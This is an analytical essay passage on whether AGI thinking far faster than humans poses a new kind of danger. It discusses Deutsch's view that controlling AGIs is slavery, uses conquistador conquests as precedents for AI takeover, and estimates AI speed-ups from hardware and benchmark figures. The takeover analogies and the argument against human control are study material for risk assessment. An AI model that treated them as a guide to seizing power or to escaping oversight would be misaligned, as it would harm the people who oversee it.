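Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Deutsch about what is possible in principle but reach the opposite conclusion about what will happen. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the online supplement to their book, they compare augmented people to cyborg horses. Someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but nobody using 1908 technology could have built one that would compete with the Model T, even with a head start of two to twenty years.

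The comparison is a little unfair to Deutsch, because the people in his argument are more like riders than horses. Riders didn't need faster horses to keep up with cars, because they could drive the cars themselves. But a car goes where its driver steers it, and an AGI with aims of its own might not.

The engineering problems are also different. The designer of a fast computer can choose every part, but someone speeding up a brain has to keep it alive and fit new parts to an organ that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already deliver information to the brain, which is good at taking in words through the eyes. An implant that did better would have to make new knowledge fit a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are still far from decoding the brain's "data format". Getting information out is hard too. Present implants let some paralysed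 people type and use a mouse, but no faster than other people can with a keyboard. If scientists began to decode the brain, AI researchers might use a half-finished version before anyone had built a good implant. Yudkowsky and Soares favour research on human enhancement anyway, because smarter people might find a way out of the problem even if they could never win a race against AI.

Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup from speeding up part of a task, gives an idea of how much of a person's thinking an add-on would need to take over. Suppose the add-on does nine tenths of the thinking instantly but has to wait for the brain to do the rest. The person then thinks ten times faster, and making the add-on faster can't raise that figure. To think 1,000 times faster, the person could leave at most a thousandth of the thinking to the brain, and to match an AGI running at a million times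 human speed, at most a millionth.

A mind like that would be almost entirely machine, and it isn't clear who would be doing the understanding. Participants in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* discussed a remark that Deutsch attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." One replied that the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together. The same participant accepted that a slow enough series of upgrades could let a future self understand anything, but the present self would be no wiser, much as a child in kindergarten can learn to manipulate logical symbols without knowing what they are for. Some minds that began as people might therefore keep pace with an AGI, while everyone who refused or couldn't afford the upgrades fell behind.

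### AGIs as members of society

A lasting difference in speed might not matter much if fast AGIs treated people well. Deutsch thinks they could be very dangerous, but only "exactly as humans are", because he regards them as people. He sharply distinguishes AGI from the AI in a chess computer, which has to obey its program. An AGI must be able to give answers that nobody specified in advance, and he doesn't believe anything can be both creative and obedient.

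In his dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch supported this with the example of someone in 1900 who wanted a machine to find a way to generate as much electricity as people could use in 2000. Nobody would have thought to tell it about the properties of the uranium atom, and a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker agreed that the machine should be free to consider any kind of knowledge, but asked why it needed to be free to choose its goals, since it could look everywhere for a better source of energy without wishing to be independent. Deutsch answered that it would have to decide whether to pursue steam, batteries or sunlight, and that it would need values it could change to decide well. This seems a large step, because an engineer can change her mind about steam engines without reconsidering whether to work for her employer. If Pinker is right,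 people could keep an AGI as a tool and use its speed for their own purposes.

Deutsch thinks that controlling AGIs in this way would be slavery, and that a slave revolt is the most plausible way for them to cause a disaster. He would give them full rights and raise them as members of an open society. Such a society has what the philosopher Karl Popper called traditions of criticism, established ways for people to challenge its ideas and rulers without destroying it. An AGI would begin with human culture, the only culture it could learn, and would revise its values as it found mistakes in them. Deutsch therefore doubts that a creative mind would keep an absurd goal, such as turning the world into paper clips.

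However, an upbringing takes time. An AGI that thought 100 times faster than people would go through 18 subjective years in about 66 days. At a million times human speed, it would grow up in less than ten minutes, too fast for a human parent to answer even its first question in time. It would have to learn from recordings of human culture or from other machines. Its makers could run it slowly until it was grown, if they were willing to wait.

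When Harris asked whether anything in principle would prevent someone from building a system with a disastrous goal, Deutsch said no. Societies have only imperfect ways of catching such mistakes. Deutsch argued that people must be able, in principle, to bridge any gap in understanding, including any gap between them and an AGI. He distinguished this from what people can achieve "if we play our cards right", which is where his hopes for raising AGIs safely belong.

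### One child in 100 million

In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch estimated that no more than about one child in 100 million becomes a serious threat to other people. That would be about 80 people in a world of eight billion. He thought people could do better with AGIs, partly because the makers would have a stake in society and would know they were doing something new.

Even 80 people could be too many if one of them had a powerful enough weapon. Patel reminded Deutsch of the economist Tyler Cowen's point that destroying things is much easier than building them. Deutsch replied that people have become safer throughout the history of civilisation. Bostrom has compared inventing things to drawing balls from a jar, where any black ball would be an invention that ends civilisation. Deutsch thinks each harmless ball drawn reduces the number of black ones left, but he accepted that the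 next could still be black.

His estimate is based on people who think at human speed. In one year, 80 dangerous people do 80 years of thinking, while a single AGI with an *s* of 10,000 does 125 times as much. Thinking is only part of what it takes to do harm, so the AGI wouldn't be 125 times as dangerous, but it also wouldn't be "one individual" in the sense the estimate uses.

Speed might also affect how often an AGI becomes dangerous. Suppose the risk of one in 100 million applies to each 80 years of thinking. An AGI that thought a million times faster than people would get through 12,500 such lifetimes in a year, so its risk of becoming dangerous would be one in 8,000 each year. Among a thousand such AGIs, the chance of at least one becoming dangerous would be roughly one in eight each year. The risk might not grow this way, because an AGI's values might settle with age, and Deutsch would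 expect extra thinking to correct errors as well as create them. But nobody has observed how a mind changes over thousands of subjective years, and we can't work that out from the human figure.

Copying also changes the estimate. If people raised 100 million AGIs separately, Deutsch's figure would suggest that about one would be dangerous, and the others could help to stop it. If they raised one and made 100 million copies, there would be only one chance in 100 million that it was dangerous, but if it was, all the copies would be too, and there would be no decent majority to restrain them. The average number of dangerous AGIs is the same in both cases. Copying could also help, since people who had raised one trustworthy AGI could copy it instead of starting again.

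Deutsch argues that an AGI would find it expensive to copy itself, because each running copy would need a share of its possessions, including its hardware. Courts could fine it, and the law already has ways to deal with a gangster who sends others to commit crimes. The expense of copying would limit an AGI that had to pay for its own computers. But a company that owned both the AGI and the data centres would have a commercial reason to run as many copies as it could sell, unless the law gave AGIs the rights that Deutsch wants for them.

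## What the comparison of medieval and modern people shows

A person today has much the same brain as a person in the year 1300 but can do far more. If that gap in ability hasn't made modern people a new kind of danger, perhaps a gap in speed wouldn't make an AGI one either. This argument has no particular author, but it is a natural way to defend the claim that a fast AGI would be like a person with better tools.

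The argument begins with a modern person, who can use a computer, a library and a rifle to do things that no medieval person could. The difference comes from tools and knowledge, since 700 years is too short for evolution to have changed the brain much. Nobody regards an accountant who owns a rifle as a new kind of threat. By the same reasoning, nobody should regard a fast AGI as one, because it would have the same kind of mind as a person and would only get more done with it.

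Deutsch comes close to this argument in his interviews. He told Harris that if he were in Oxford in December with no technology, he would die within hours. Creating knowledge takes effort, he said, but once someone has invented clothes, they keep people warm automatically. He told Patel that to understand quantum computers, someone who thought as people did before the Enlightenment would have to learn English and much else in modern culture, such as thinking in terms of logic instead of pride or fear. He thinks this would take a lot of education but not a new brain.

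The step about the accountant is weaker. The people who find the accountant harmless have computers, police forces and rifles of their own. The defenders of a medieval castle might have seen anyone who arrived with a rifle and plenty of ammunition as a threat.

### A long calculation by hand and by computer

Some kinds of thinking have already sped up by more than any factor that Harris or Critch imagined for an AGI. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computers had become between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. The person in his comparison takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

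Suppose a royal treasury wants to estimate the revenue from a new tax on a million households, and each household requires one such multiplication. A clerk would need about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. (A medieval clerk would probably have used a counting board, so the time might differ.) A computer that does a billion multiplications a second, which is slow by current standards, would finish in a thousandth of a second, making it 80 billion times faster than the clerk.

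But the treasurer also has to decide which records to trust, what rate to charge and whether the households would revolt. If those decisions take four working weeks, the computer doesn't shorten them. The whole job gets done about 140 times faster, which is a huge improvement but far less than 80 billion times, because the treasurer's decisions are now the slow part.

An AGI with an *s* of 1,000,000 would do the treasurer's four weeks of thinking in about half a second, though it would be far slower than the computer at multiplication if it worked the sums out as a person does. Modern people are used to machines that are billions of times faster than they are, but those machines speed up particular steps, and a person still makes the judgements at the usual pace. An AGI's speed-up factor would apply to the judgements as well.

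### Alice and Bob

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) uses two imaginary people to explain where human power comes from. Alice is a Stone Age genius, and Bob is an ordinary present-day American. Fetching a pot of water could take Alice a day of hard work. Bob can order drinks from other continents, as well as furniture, electronics and information.

Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly that of other people, who shared and accumulated discoveries over many generations. Bob can also coordinate with others more easily. He has banks, instant messages and the internet, whereas Alice might at most hope for an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace uses the phrase "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes" to describe what human-level intelligence achieves without this inheritance.

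Faster thinking alone would not have helped Alice much. If she had thought a million times faster than her neighbours, she would still have walked to the river at the usual pace, though she would have had subjective years to plan each trip. She might have worked out some good mathematics in that time, but she would have had to go and look to find out which plants were poisonous or which rocks contained copper.

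Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily do better than people at extracting information from humanity's shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, an AI that could read what people have written might gain much of the advantage that Bob has over Alice. Grace isn't certain about this, because people also learn by copying habits and working alongside others. A factory, for example, contains the results of a great deal of thought that even its owner may be unable to write down. She expects that AI systems could learn these things too, if people give them the same opportunities.

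Bob's power also depends on what other people let him do. He has legal rights and can earn wages, and he would have more influence if he were president. An AI might have no rights, wages or political office. People could own it, sell its work and keep the money. Its work would then add to the knowledge everyone uses without making the AI richer.

Grace uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to show how little one extra mind may matter. The brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined the project, but it still took about 100,000 people several years. She concludes that nobody should expect an entity somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society.

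This is a good argument against fearing an AGI that is only a little better than a person, but it is weaker against one that is far faster. If the project took three years, its staff put in about 300,000 years of work. An AGI with an *s* of 100 would need 3,000 years to do that much thinking, but one with an *s* of 1,000,000 would need less than four months. However, most of those workers were building and running plants, and the AGI would still have needed people for physical work such as pouring concrete.

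### When unequal societies met

Societies with very different weapons and experience have met many times, although medieval people never met modern ones. The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires and the battle of Omdurman in Sudan are among the most lopsided cases. Estimates of troop numbers and losses vary, especially for the sixteenth-century conquests.

| Encounter | Invaders | Defenders | Invaders' losses | Defenders' losses |
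|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 900–1,300 Spanish infantry and 86 cavalry, with 50,000–200,000 local allies | about 80,000 warriors or more | 450–860 Spaniards and 20,000 allies | about 100,000 warriors killed, and at least 40,000 civilians killed or captured |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 Spaniards | 3,000–8,000 guards | one killed, one wounded | 2,000–3,000 killed, 7,000 captured |
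| Omdurman, 1898 | 8,200 British, 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops | 35,000–50,000 | 47–48 killed, 382 wounded | 12,000 killed, 13,000 wounded, 5,000 captured |

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. He entered the city as a guest and took the emperor hostage. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out, and between 800 and 1,200 Spaniards drowned or were killed by the Aztecs in one night. He came back the next year with a huge army of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, a state that resented Aztec power. Spaniards made up less than 3 percent of the force that took the city. Smallpox, which the Europeans had brought to Mexico, had by then killed a large part of the population. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them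 too.

In 1532, Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his half-brother. Pizarro said he came in peace, then ambushed and captured the emperor in the town square of Cajamarca. Many of the people his men killed were unarmed attendants, and the Inca army outside the town fled. But the Incas continued to resist. A later revolt destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the last independent Inca state held out until 1572. The Spaniards depended on local allies here as well, and had perhaps 150,000 of them by 1535.

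At Omdurman, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats fought the forces of the Mahdist State, which had ruled Sudan since the 1880s. The Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 250 of its opponents for each soldier it lost. No epidemic is needed to explain that result. Local troops still mattered, since Egyptians and Sudanese made up two thirds of the winning army. Thirteen years earlier, though, the Mahdists had captured Khartoum from a better-equipped Egyptian garrison under a British general.

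To Atahualpa's court, Pizarro's men would have come close to meeting all three tests for a new kind of risk. They could do things that nobody in the empire could match in time, they struck before the guards could respond, and they had aims of their own. Yet they were ordinary human beings, so showing that an AGI has the same kind of mind as a person does not show that people can live safely beside it.

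### How much of the victory came from technology

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies how AI might develop, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. He pointed out that the conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and spent much of their time fighting one another. Their technology was better than their opponents', but he did not think it was overwhelmingly better.

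His third example was Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and neither plague nor civil war had weakened them. Kokotajlo chose three conquerors from the same part of Europe and the same few decades because it was hard to believe that all three were just lucky or exceptionally gifted.

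Kokotajlo thought their other advantage was cunning, which came mostly from experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for generations. Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. A new AGI would have no experience of conquest, but it could spend subjective years studying other people's.

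Readers of the essay raised several objections. Matthew Barnett argued that disease was the main cause of the American conquests and that the essay was misleading about what a small advantage could achieve. Smallpox had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war. Barnett also noted that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century. Africans were already resistant to the diseases that had devastated the Americas, and Europeans needed quinine to survive malaria. Another objection was that Afonso had taken only ports rather than whole civilisations.

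Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had killed 90 percent of the population, the conquerors would still have been outnumbered by around 1,000 to 1, instead of 10,000 to 1. Barnett replied that a society that loses nine tenths of its people is in chaos, so it is much weaker than an intact society of the same remaining size. Kokotajlo also pointed out that Cortés had seized the emperor and found his main allies before smallpox struck the Aztecs. But the Aztecs also expelled him before the epidemic and lost to him after it. He had gained many more allies in between, so we can't tell from the order of events whether disease or allies mattered more.

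Another reader thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the technology. The reader quoted a military historian who put Native American armies "thousands of years behind" those of Old World farming societies. On this account, the decisive advantages were old ones, such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations, many of which a Roman legion would have had. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo himself had guessed that steel armour would prove the most important technology, followed by horses and steel weapons, with guns last, though he gave that exact order only a 20 percent chance of being right.

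Kokotajlo then read several histories of the conquests and said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed. He was judging his own argument, however, and Barnett's objection still applies to Mexico and Peru. Omdurman and the Indian Ocean show more clearly that better equipment can be enough to win without an epidemic. But the winning army at Omdurman had a powerful state behind it, and Afonso's case is about controlling trade. None of the examples shows that a small group with a modest advantage would usually win.

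### Japan after 1853

Japan also faced a large technological gap, and closed much of it. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with warships to demand that Japan open its ports. *Your Book Review*, an essay on the autobiography of the Japanese writer Yukichi Fukuzawa, notes that the Japanese had recently watched Britain attack China over trade policy. Japan agreed by treaty to open some ports, and used the time afterward to learn from the countries that threatened it.

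Kokotajlo discusses Japan in a comment on his AI Impacts essay. The Dutch warned the Japanese government about Perry's expedition before it arrived. Japan's actual ruler stayed well away from the visitors, so Perry had no chance to do what Pizarro had done. Kokotajlo thinks this knowledge of the outside world helped Japan, but suspects that greater unity among the Japanese, or less greed among the Americans, may have mattered more.

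Much of the learning was deliberate. *Meiji Japan's borrowing from the West was massive, conscious, and planned* (2019), a blog post quoting the historian and geographer Jared Diamond, describes how Japan modelled its navy on Britain's and its army on Germany's. Japan also brought in foreign teachers and sent observers abroad.

Even so, industrialization took decades. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2024) found that Japan was still exporting mostly raw materials 25 years after it opened to free trade in 1858. In the 15 years after the Meiji Restoration, the change of government in 1868, manufactured goods fell from 29 to 21 percent of exports. Their share then tripled between 1883 and 1896.

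The three economists think the delay had a lot to do with access to technical books. In 1870, 84 percent of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and Japanese had no words for many of the machines. The government had to pay for dictionaries before translators could do much, and 74 percent of the translators the economists could identify worked for the government. By 1890 Japan's national library had more technical books than the libraries of Germany or Italy. The industries with the most to gain from this knowledge then grew fastest, which they had not done before the books appeared. Other Asian countries had the same decades to catch up but far fewer technical books, and their industries did not follow this pattern. So time to copy a technology is not enough unless people can also find out how it works.

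Japan's industrialization is good evidence for part of the medieval comparison. Japan had no modern textile or weaving mills in 1870, but by 1910 its mills produced 96 and 98 percent as much output per unit of capital as British ones. Japanese brains had not changed in those 40 years, so an observer in 1870 would have been wrong to conclude from the gap in output that the British had a different kind of mind. Someone who sees an AGI do in a day what takes people years should likewise be slow to conclude that it has a different kind of mind.

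The comparison does not establish that the outcome would be safe. Japan had about 43 years between Perry's arrival and the end of its sudden shift to manufacturing in 1896. Other countries kept improving their technology, but only at human speed, so Japan could gain on them. An AGI with an *s* of 100 would do 43 years of human thinking in about five months. With an *s* of 1,000,000, it would need about 23 minutes.

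### Rivals in the same century

The accountant with the rifle seems harmless partly because nobody from 1300 has to face the rifle. Medieval and modern people never competed for land or power. Modern people are descended from medieval ones, and each generation had a lifetime to get used to whatever was new. An AGI would exist alongside the people it had outpaced and might compete with them for land and electricity. The meeting at Cajamarca and Perry's arrival in Japan are therefore closer comparisons than the one between medieval and modern people.

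The accountant's neighbours can also buy a rifle or a computer. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had produced about 1,500 calculating machines by 1890 and about 910,000 by 1920. A Burroughs adding machine made a clerk six times faster, and any firm that could afford one could give its clerks the same advantage. According to the Bennett School (2023), a policy institute at the University of Cambridge, the cost of computing later fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in about two decades, depending on the measure.

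Copying an attacker's technology helps defenders only if they do it soon enough. A reader of the conquistador essay suggested that the lateen, a triangular sail that let Afonso's ships sail against the wind, gave them an important advantage. Kokotajlo found an account in which local sailors adopted the lateen within 20 years of the Portuguese arrival. Historians may dispute that account, but it illustrates the problem, because Afonso took only seven years to seize his ports. The rivals of a fast AGI might need to copy its advantage within weeks, and Deutsch's proposal that people speed up their own thinking would have to work just as quickly.

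Rifles and adding machines have no aims, so whoever acquires one can use it. If Japan bought a foreign warship, its guns would work as well for Japan as for the previous owners. In the conquest of Mexico, the aims belonged to Cortés and his allies, not to their cannons and horses. His allies' experience shows the risk of helping a stronger party whose aims only partly match one's own. An AGI that acted only for its owners would be more like the warship, and people could use one to defend themselves against another. If AGIs had aims of their own, people who acquired a second one for defense might take the same risk as Cortés's allies.

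## How much faster than people AI thinks

The size of *s* determines whether people would have decades to catch up with a fast AGI, as Japan had with the industrial powers, or only minutes. The largest estimates come from comparing computer parts with brain parts. Bostrom's figures, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises, make computer components ten million times faster than neurons, the ratio Critch used, and computer signals about two million times faster than nerve signals. A processor ticks about two billion times a second, while a neuron fires at most about 200 times. Signals in a computer can approach the speed of light, while the fastest nerve fibres carry them at around 120 metres a second.

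These ratios don't measure how much faster an AI would think. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed for the extra operations a chip may need, but a brain also has about 86 billion neurons working in parallel. If a single component ten million times faster than a neuron did their work one neuron at a time, with one tick for each, it would be 8,600 times slower than the brain. Real chips work in parallel too, but they still need many ticks to produce each result.

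One reader of Critch's argument pointed out that the best programs for identifying objects in video struggle to process 60 frames a second on modern hardware, even though a processor runs about 33 million clock cycles per frame at that rate. These programs are also usually much smaller than the AI systems that worry Critch. The reader found a 100-fold speed-up entirely plausible, especially for a machine that used 100 times the energy, and thought most of Critch's argument would still work at that speed.

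Another reader objected that running a whole mind so fast would produce more heat than anyone could remove. This reader estimated that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, which is higher than Bostrom's figure, and that typical ones fire about once a second. A brain's quickest reactions therefore depend on a few fast routes. A machine could likewise put an urgent skill into a small, fast program and do the rest of its thinking more slowly. If so, *s* would be much larger for reflexes than for reasoning.

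### One token at a time

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are language models, which write in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. They write one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. To produce each token, chips must run the text so far through dozens of layers of calculation, using billions of stored numbers called weights.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how fast chips can do this. In the simplest case, one chip holds the whole model and reads every weight from memory for each token. The time per token is then whichever of these is larger:

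*pN* / *B* (reading the weights) or 2*Nb* / *C* (doing the arithmetic)

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes per weight, *B* the bytes the chip can read per second, *b* the number of requests it handles together, and *C* the calculations it can do per second.

Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second. If a model has 70 billion one-byte weights, the chip takes 21 milliseconds to read them for each token, which limits each user to about 47 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one user's token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip could serve about 300 users at once before the arithmetic slowed any of them down, as long as their conversations were short.

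Splitting the model among several chips shortens the time spent reading its weights, but the chips then have to exchange partial results several times in each layer. In a simple version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 chips. Each token then takes about 1.6 milliseconds of reading and 2.6 milliseconds of communication between chips. With 100 chips, the same formula gives only about 160 tokens a second, because the extra communication takes more time than the faster reading saves.

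Better hardware has raised these limits slowly. Erdil finds that doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by 20 percent or less, and that each new generation of Nvidia chips has produced tokens about 25 percent faster at a fixed cost. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about ten generations. Software can help more. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once, which can double the speed.

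By the same calculation, today's language models are far from an *s* of 1,000,000. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second. A model a million times faster would have 0.3 microseconds for each token, but a single message between neighbouring chips takes about one microsecond. At Critch's figure of ten million times, Llama 3 70B would have to finish more than five of its 320 successive matrix multiplications in each clock cycle of a two-gigahertz processor. An AGI with a different design might need far fewer steps, so this doesn't rule out such speeds, but running today's models on slightly better chips would not reach them.

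### What speed costs

A company can run its chips to serve many users slowly or one user quickly. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) compares the first to a bus and the second to a Ferrari to explain why faster service costs more. With fewer users on each chip, each user gets answers sooner but pays for a larger share of the hardware.

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds. Anthropic's *Fast mode* makes its Claude models up to 2.5 times faster. A million tokens of output from Claude Fable 5.2 cost $80 in this mode, twice the standard price of $40 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI charges more for a larger gain in speed. According to its *Flagship models*, Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.2 costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at half price for work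 that isn't urgent.

The cost per hour rises faster than the price per token because a faster model also writes more tokens each hour. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 60 tokens a second without stopping, its output would cost about $8.60 an hour at the standard price. At eight times that speed and six times the price, it would cost about $415 an hour. Some lawyers charge more than that, but running thousands of copies at full speed would be expensive.

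Buyers don't always get the advertised speed. Xie and colleagues found that the fast mode of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, first produced more than 100 tokens a second, compared with 40 in standard mode, but later slowed to about 70. Even so, the fast mode, which cost six times the standard price, accounted for 80 percent of their firm's AI spending in April 2026, and many of the firm's engineers refused to switch to a newer model without a fast mode.

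The largest gains have come from chips that keep the weights next to the circuits that use them. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, about 21 centimetres across. According to Cerebras (2026), the chip's memory can deliver 21 petabytes a second, about 6,400 times as much as an H100's. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens a second on these chips, 14 times its standard speed. Standard service may use newer chips than the H100, but the gap between 6,400 and 14 still shows that users may get only a small part of a gain in one component.

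Xie and colleagues put each wafer's power use at 25 kilowatts, about as much as 1,250 human brains at 20 watts each. Cooling a wafer takes around 100 litres of liquid a minute. One wafer can serve several users, but GPT-5.6 Sol is too big for one wafer and has to run across several.

Ordinary chips now run AI faster too. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026), Dion Harris of Nvidia reports that Nvidia's chips can run GPT-6 Astra up to eight times faster than in standard mode. OpenAI used its own AI models to improve the software that makes this possible, so AI is already helping to make AI faster.

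### Measured writing speeds

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how fast models write. The following table combines early November 2026 figures from its *LLM Leaderboard* with two speeds on Cerebras chips: the maximum OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis's measurement of Kimi K2.6, a large open model, reported in VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). For comparison, an adult speaks at about 150 words a minute and types at about 50.

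| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Times faster than speech | Times faster than typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 67 | 3,000 | 20 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 89 | 4,000 | 27 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 94 | 4,200 | 28 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 225 | 675 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 44,000 | 290 | 880 |
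| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 | 470 | 1,400 |

The best models write about 20 to 30 times faster than people talk. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 17 minutes to read what Gemini 4 Carbon writes in one. The fastest models tend to be less able. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the third fastest on the leaderboard at 428 tokens a second, scores 14 on Artificial Analysis's combined measure of ability, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

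Words per minute are an imperfect measure of thinking speed for both people and models. Someone planning a route or choosing a chess move may hardly use words, and a model may write thousands of words to work out something a person sees at once. Comparing a model's writing speed with a person's speaking speed gives a fair estimate of *s* only if both need about the same number of words to reach the same conclusion.

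Models read much faster than they write, because they can process all the words of a document at once. By Erdil's figures, eight H100 chips running a model the size of Llama 3 70B at half their peak rate could process a 7,500-word report in about 0.4 seconds. A person would need about half an hour, which makes *s* for reading nearly 5,000. However, the model may have to write out a lot of reasoning before it can use what it has read.

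### Time to finish a task

A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to answer, because leading models often write out their reasoning before they reply. Users can choose how much effort a model puts in. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort writes three times as fast as Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort. But Haiku takes 282 seconds to finish a reply, while Opus takes 29, and Haiku has a lower ability score.

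Claude Opus 5.5 takes 17 seconds to finish a reply at low effort. At maximum effort it takes 633 seconds, nearly all of them before the first word of the answer appears. If it writes its reasoning at the same speed as its answers, it produces about 59,000 tokens in that time, roughly the length of a short novel. A person would need almost five hours to say that much aloud, so by that comparison the model is 28 times faster. But the answer is only about 375 words long, and a person who already knew what to say could type it in seven and a half minutes, which would make the model slower than that person, with an *s* of about 0.7.

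This means that *s* depends on which person a system is competing with as well as on the task. It doesn't make the expert a faster thinker in general, because the expert may have spent years learning the answer, while the model may be working it out afresh.

Cerebras compared how long GPT-5.6 Sol took to finish tasks at its standard and Ultrafast speeds. On a sample of legal, financial and engineering jobs from GDPval, a test of professional work, Ultrafast finished 5.6 times sooner with results of similar quality. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it completed successful work 6.9 times sooner. Cerebras was testing its own product, but both gains are still much smaller than the 14-fold increase in writing speed that OpenAI advertises.

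Besides writing, agents spend time running programs, searching for documents and waiting for other computers to reply. If writing did become 14 times faster throughout the GDPval jobs, Amdahl's law implies that about 12 percent of the original time went on steps that didn't speed up. Even instant writing would then make the jobs only about 8.7 times faster. The limit would be about 12.6 times for the exam questions, where writing takes up more of the time. Both limits would be higher if the actual writing speed was below the advertised maximum, because the other steps would then account for less of the time.

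Both tests compare the model with itself, so they don't show how much faster it is than a person. Measuring that would require timing a skilled person and an agent on the same job, done to the same standard. Suppose an accountant needs eight hours for a report and an agent at standard speed needs one. The agent's *s* is 8, and a 5.6-fold gain would raise it to about 45. But if the agent needs ten hours because it keeps trying approaches that don't work, its *s* is 0.8, and the same gain would raise it only to about 4.5.

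Failed attempts lower *s* further. An agent that takes a tenth of a person's time per attempt but succeeds only half the time needs two attempts on average, so it is five times faster than the person, provided that someone can recognise a failure immediately. If a person has to redo the work to check it, no time is saved. Working faster doesn't help with a job that the agent can't do at all.

These figures suggest that the smaller speed-ups in the case for danger are achievable for some kinds of work. Aguirre imagines a company that runs 50 times faster than its executive, and Ricón imagines employees who think 100 times faster than other people. GPT-5.6 Sol can already write more than 200 times faster than people speak. An agent with an *s* of 25 that also works through nights and weekends does about 105 times as much in a calendar week as someone who works 40 hours. No similar evidence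 supports Sam Harris's factor of a million. The following estimates apply to current systems, and those for writing and reasoning assume that people and models need about the same number of words.

| Kind of work | Plausible *s* | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in a 7,500-word report | nearly 5,000 | Calculated from Erdil, for eight H100 chips |
| Writing out text, leading models | 60–85 | Artificial Analysis, compared with typing |
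| Reasoning in words, leading models | 20–28 | Artificial Analysis, compared with speech |
| Reasoning in words, specialised chips | up to about 225 | OpenAI, compared with speech |
| Giving a 375-word answer the person already knows | 0.7–26 | Artificial Analysis, for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum and low effort, compared with typing |
| Professional tasks, specialised chips | 5.6 times the agent's *s* at standard speed | Cerebras, from GDPval |
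| Hard academic questions, specialised chips | 6.9 times the model's *s* at standard speed | Cerebras, from Humanity's Last Exam |

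## Whether faster thinking produces new abilities

A dog whose mind ran a million times faster than normal would do a thousand years of thinking in just under nine hours. Vinge doubted that this would give it any human insight, so he thought speed was the less important of the two ways a machine might surpass people.

The more important one was strong superhumanity, in which the thinking itself is better. He couldn't say precisely what it would be like, but he guessed that such a mind would be a society of cooperating parts, and that some parts as able as a person might do only routine signal processing. If the danger lies in better thinking, *s* measures the wrong thing. A dog couldn't understand its owner's decision to sell the house even if the owner made it more slowly.

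The usual reply is that a person can build on earlier results and a dog mostly can't. Someone who proves a small theorem can write it down and use it later, so a thousand years of human thinking is more than the same year repeated. Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers is a strong version of this reply. Vinge's own essay also gives it some support. He wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. In that case, a gain in speed was a large part of what separated people from other animals, but it came from the new ability to imagine what would happen, not from quicker neurons.

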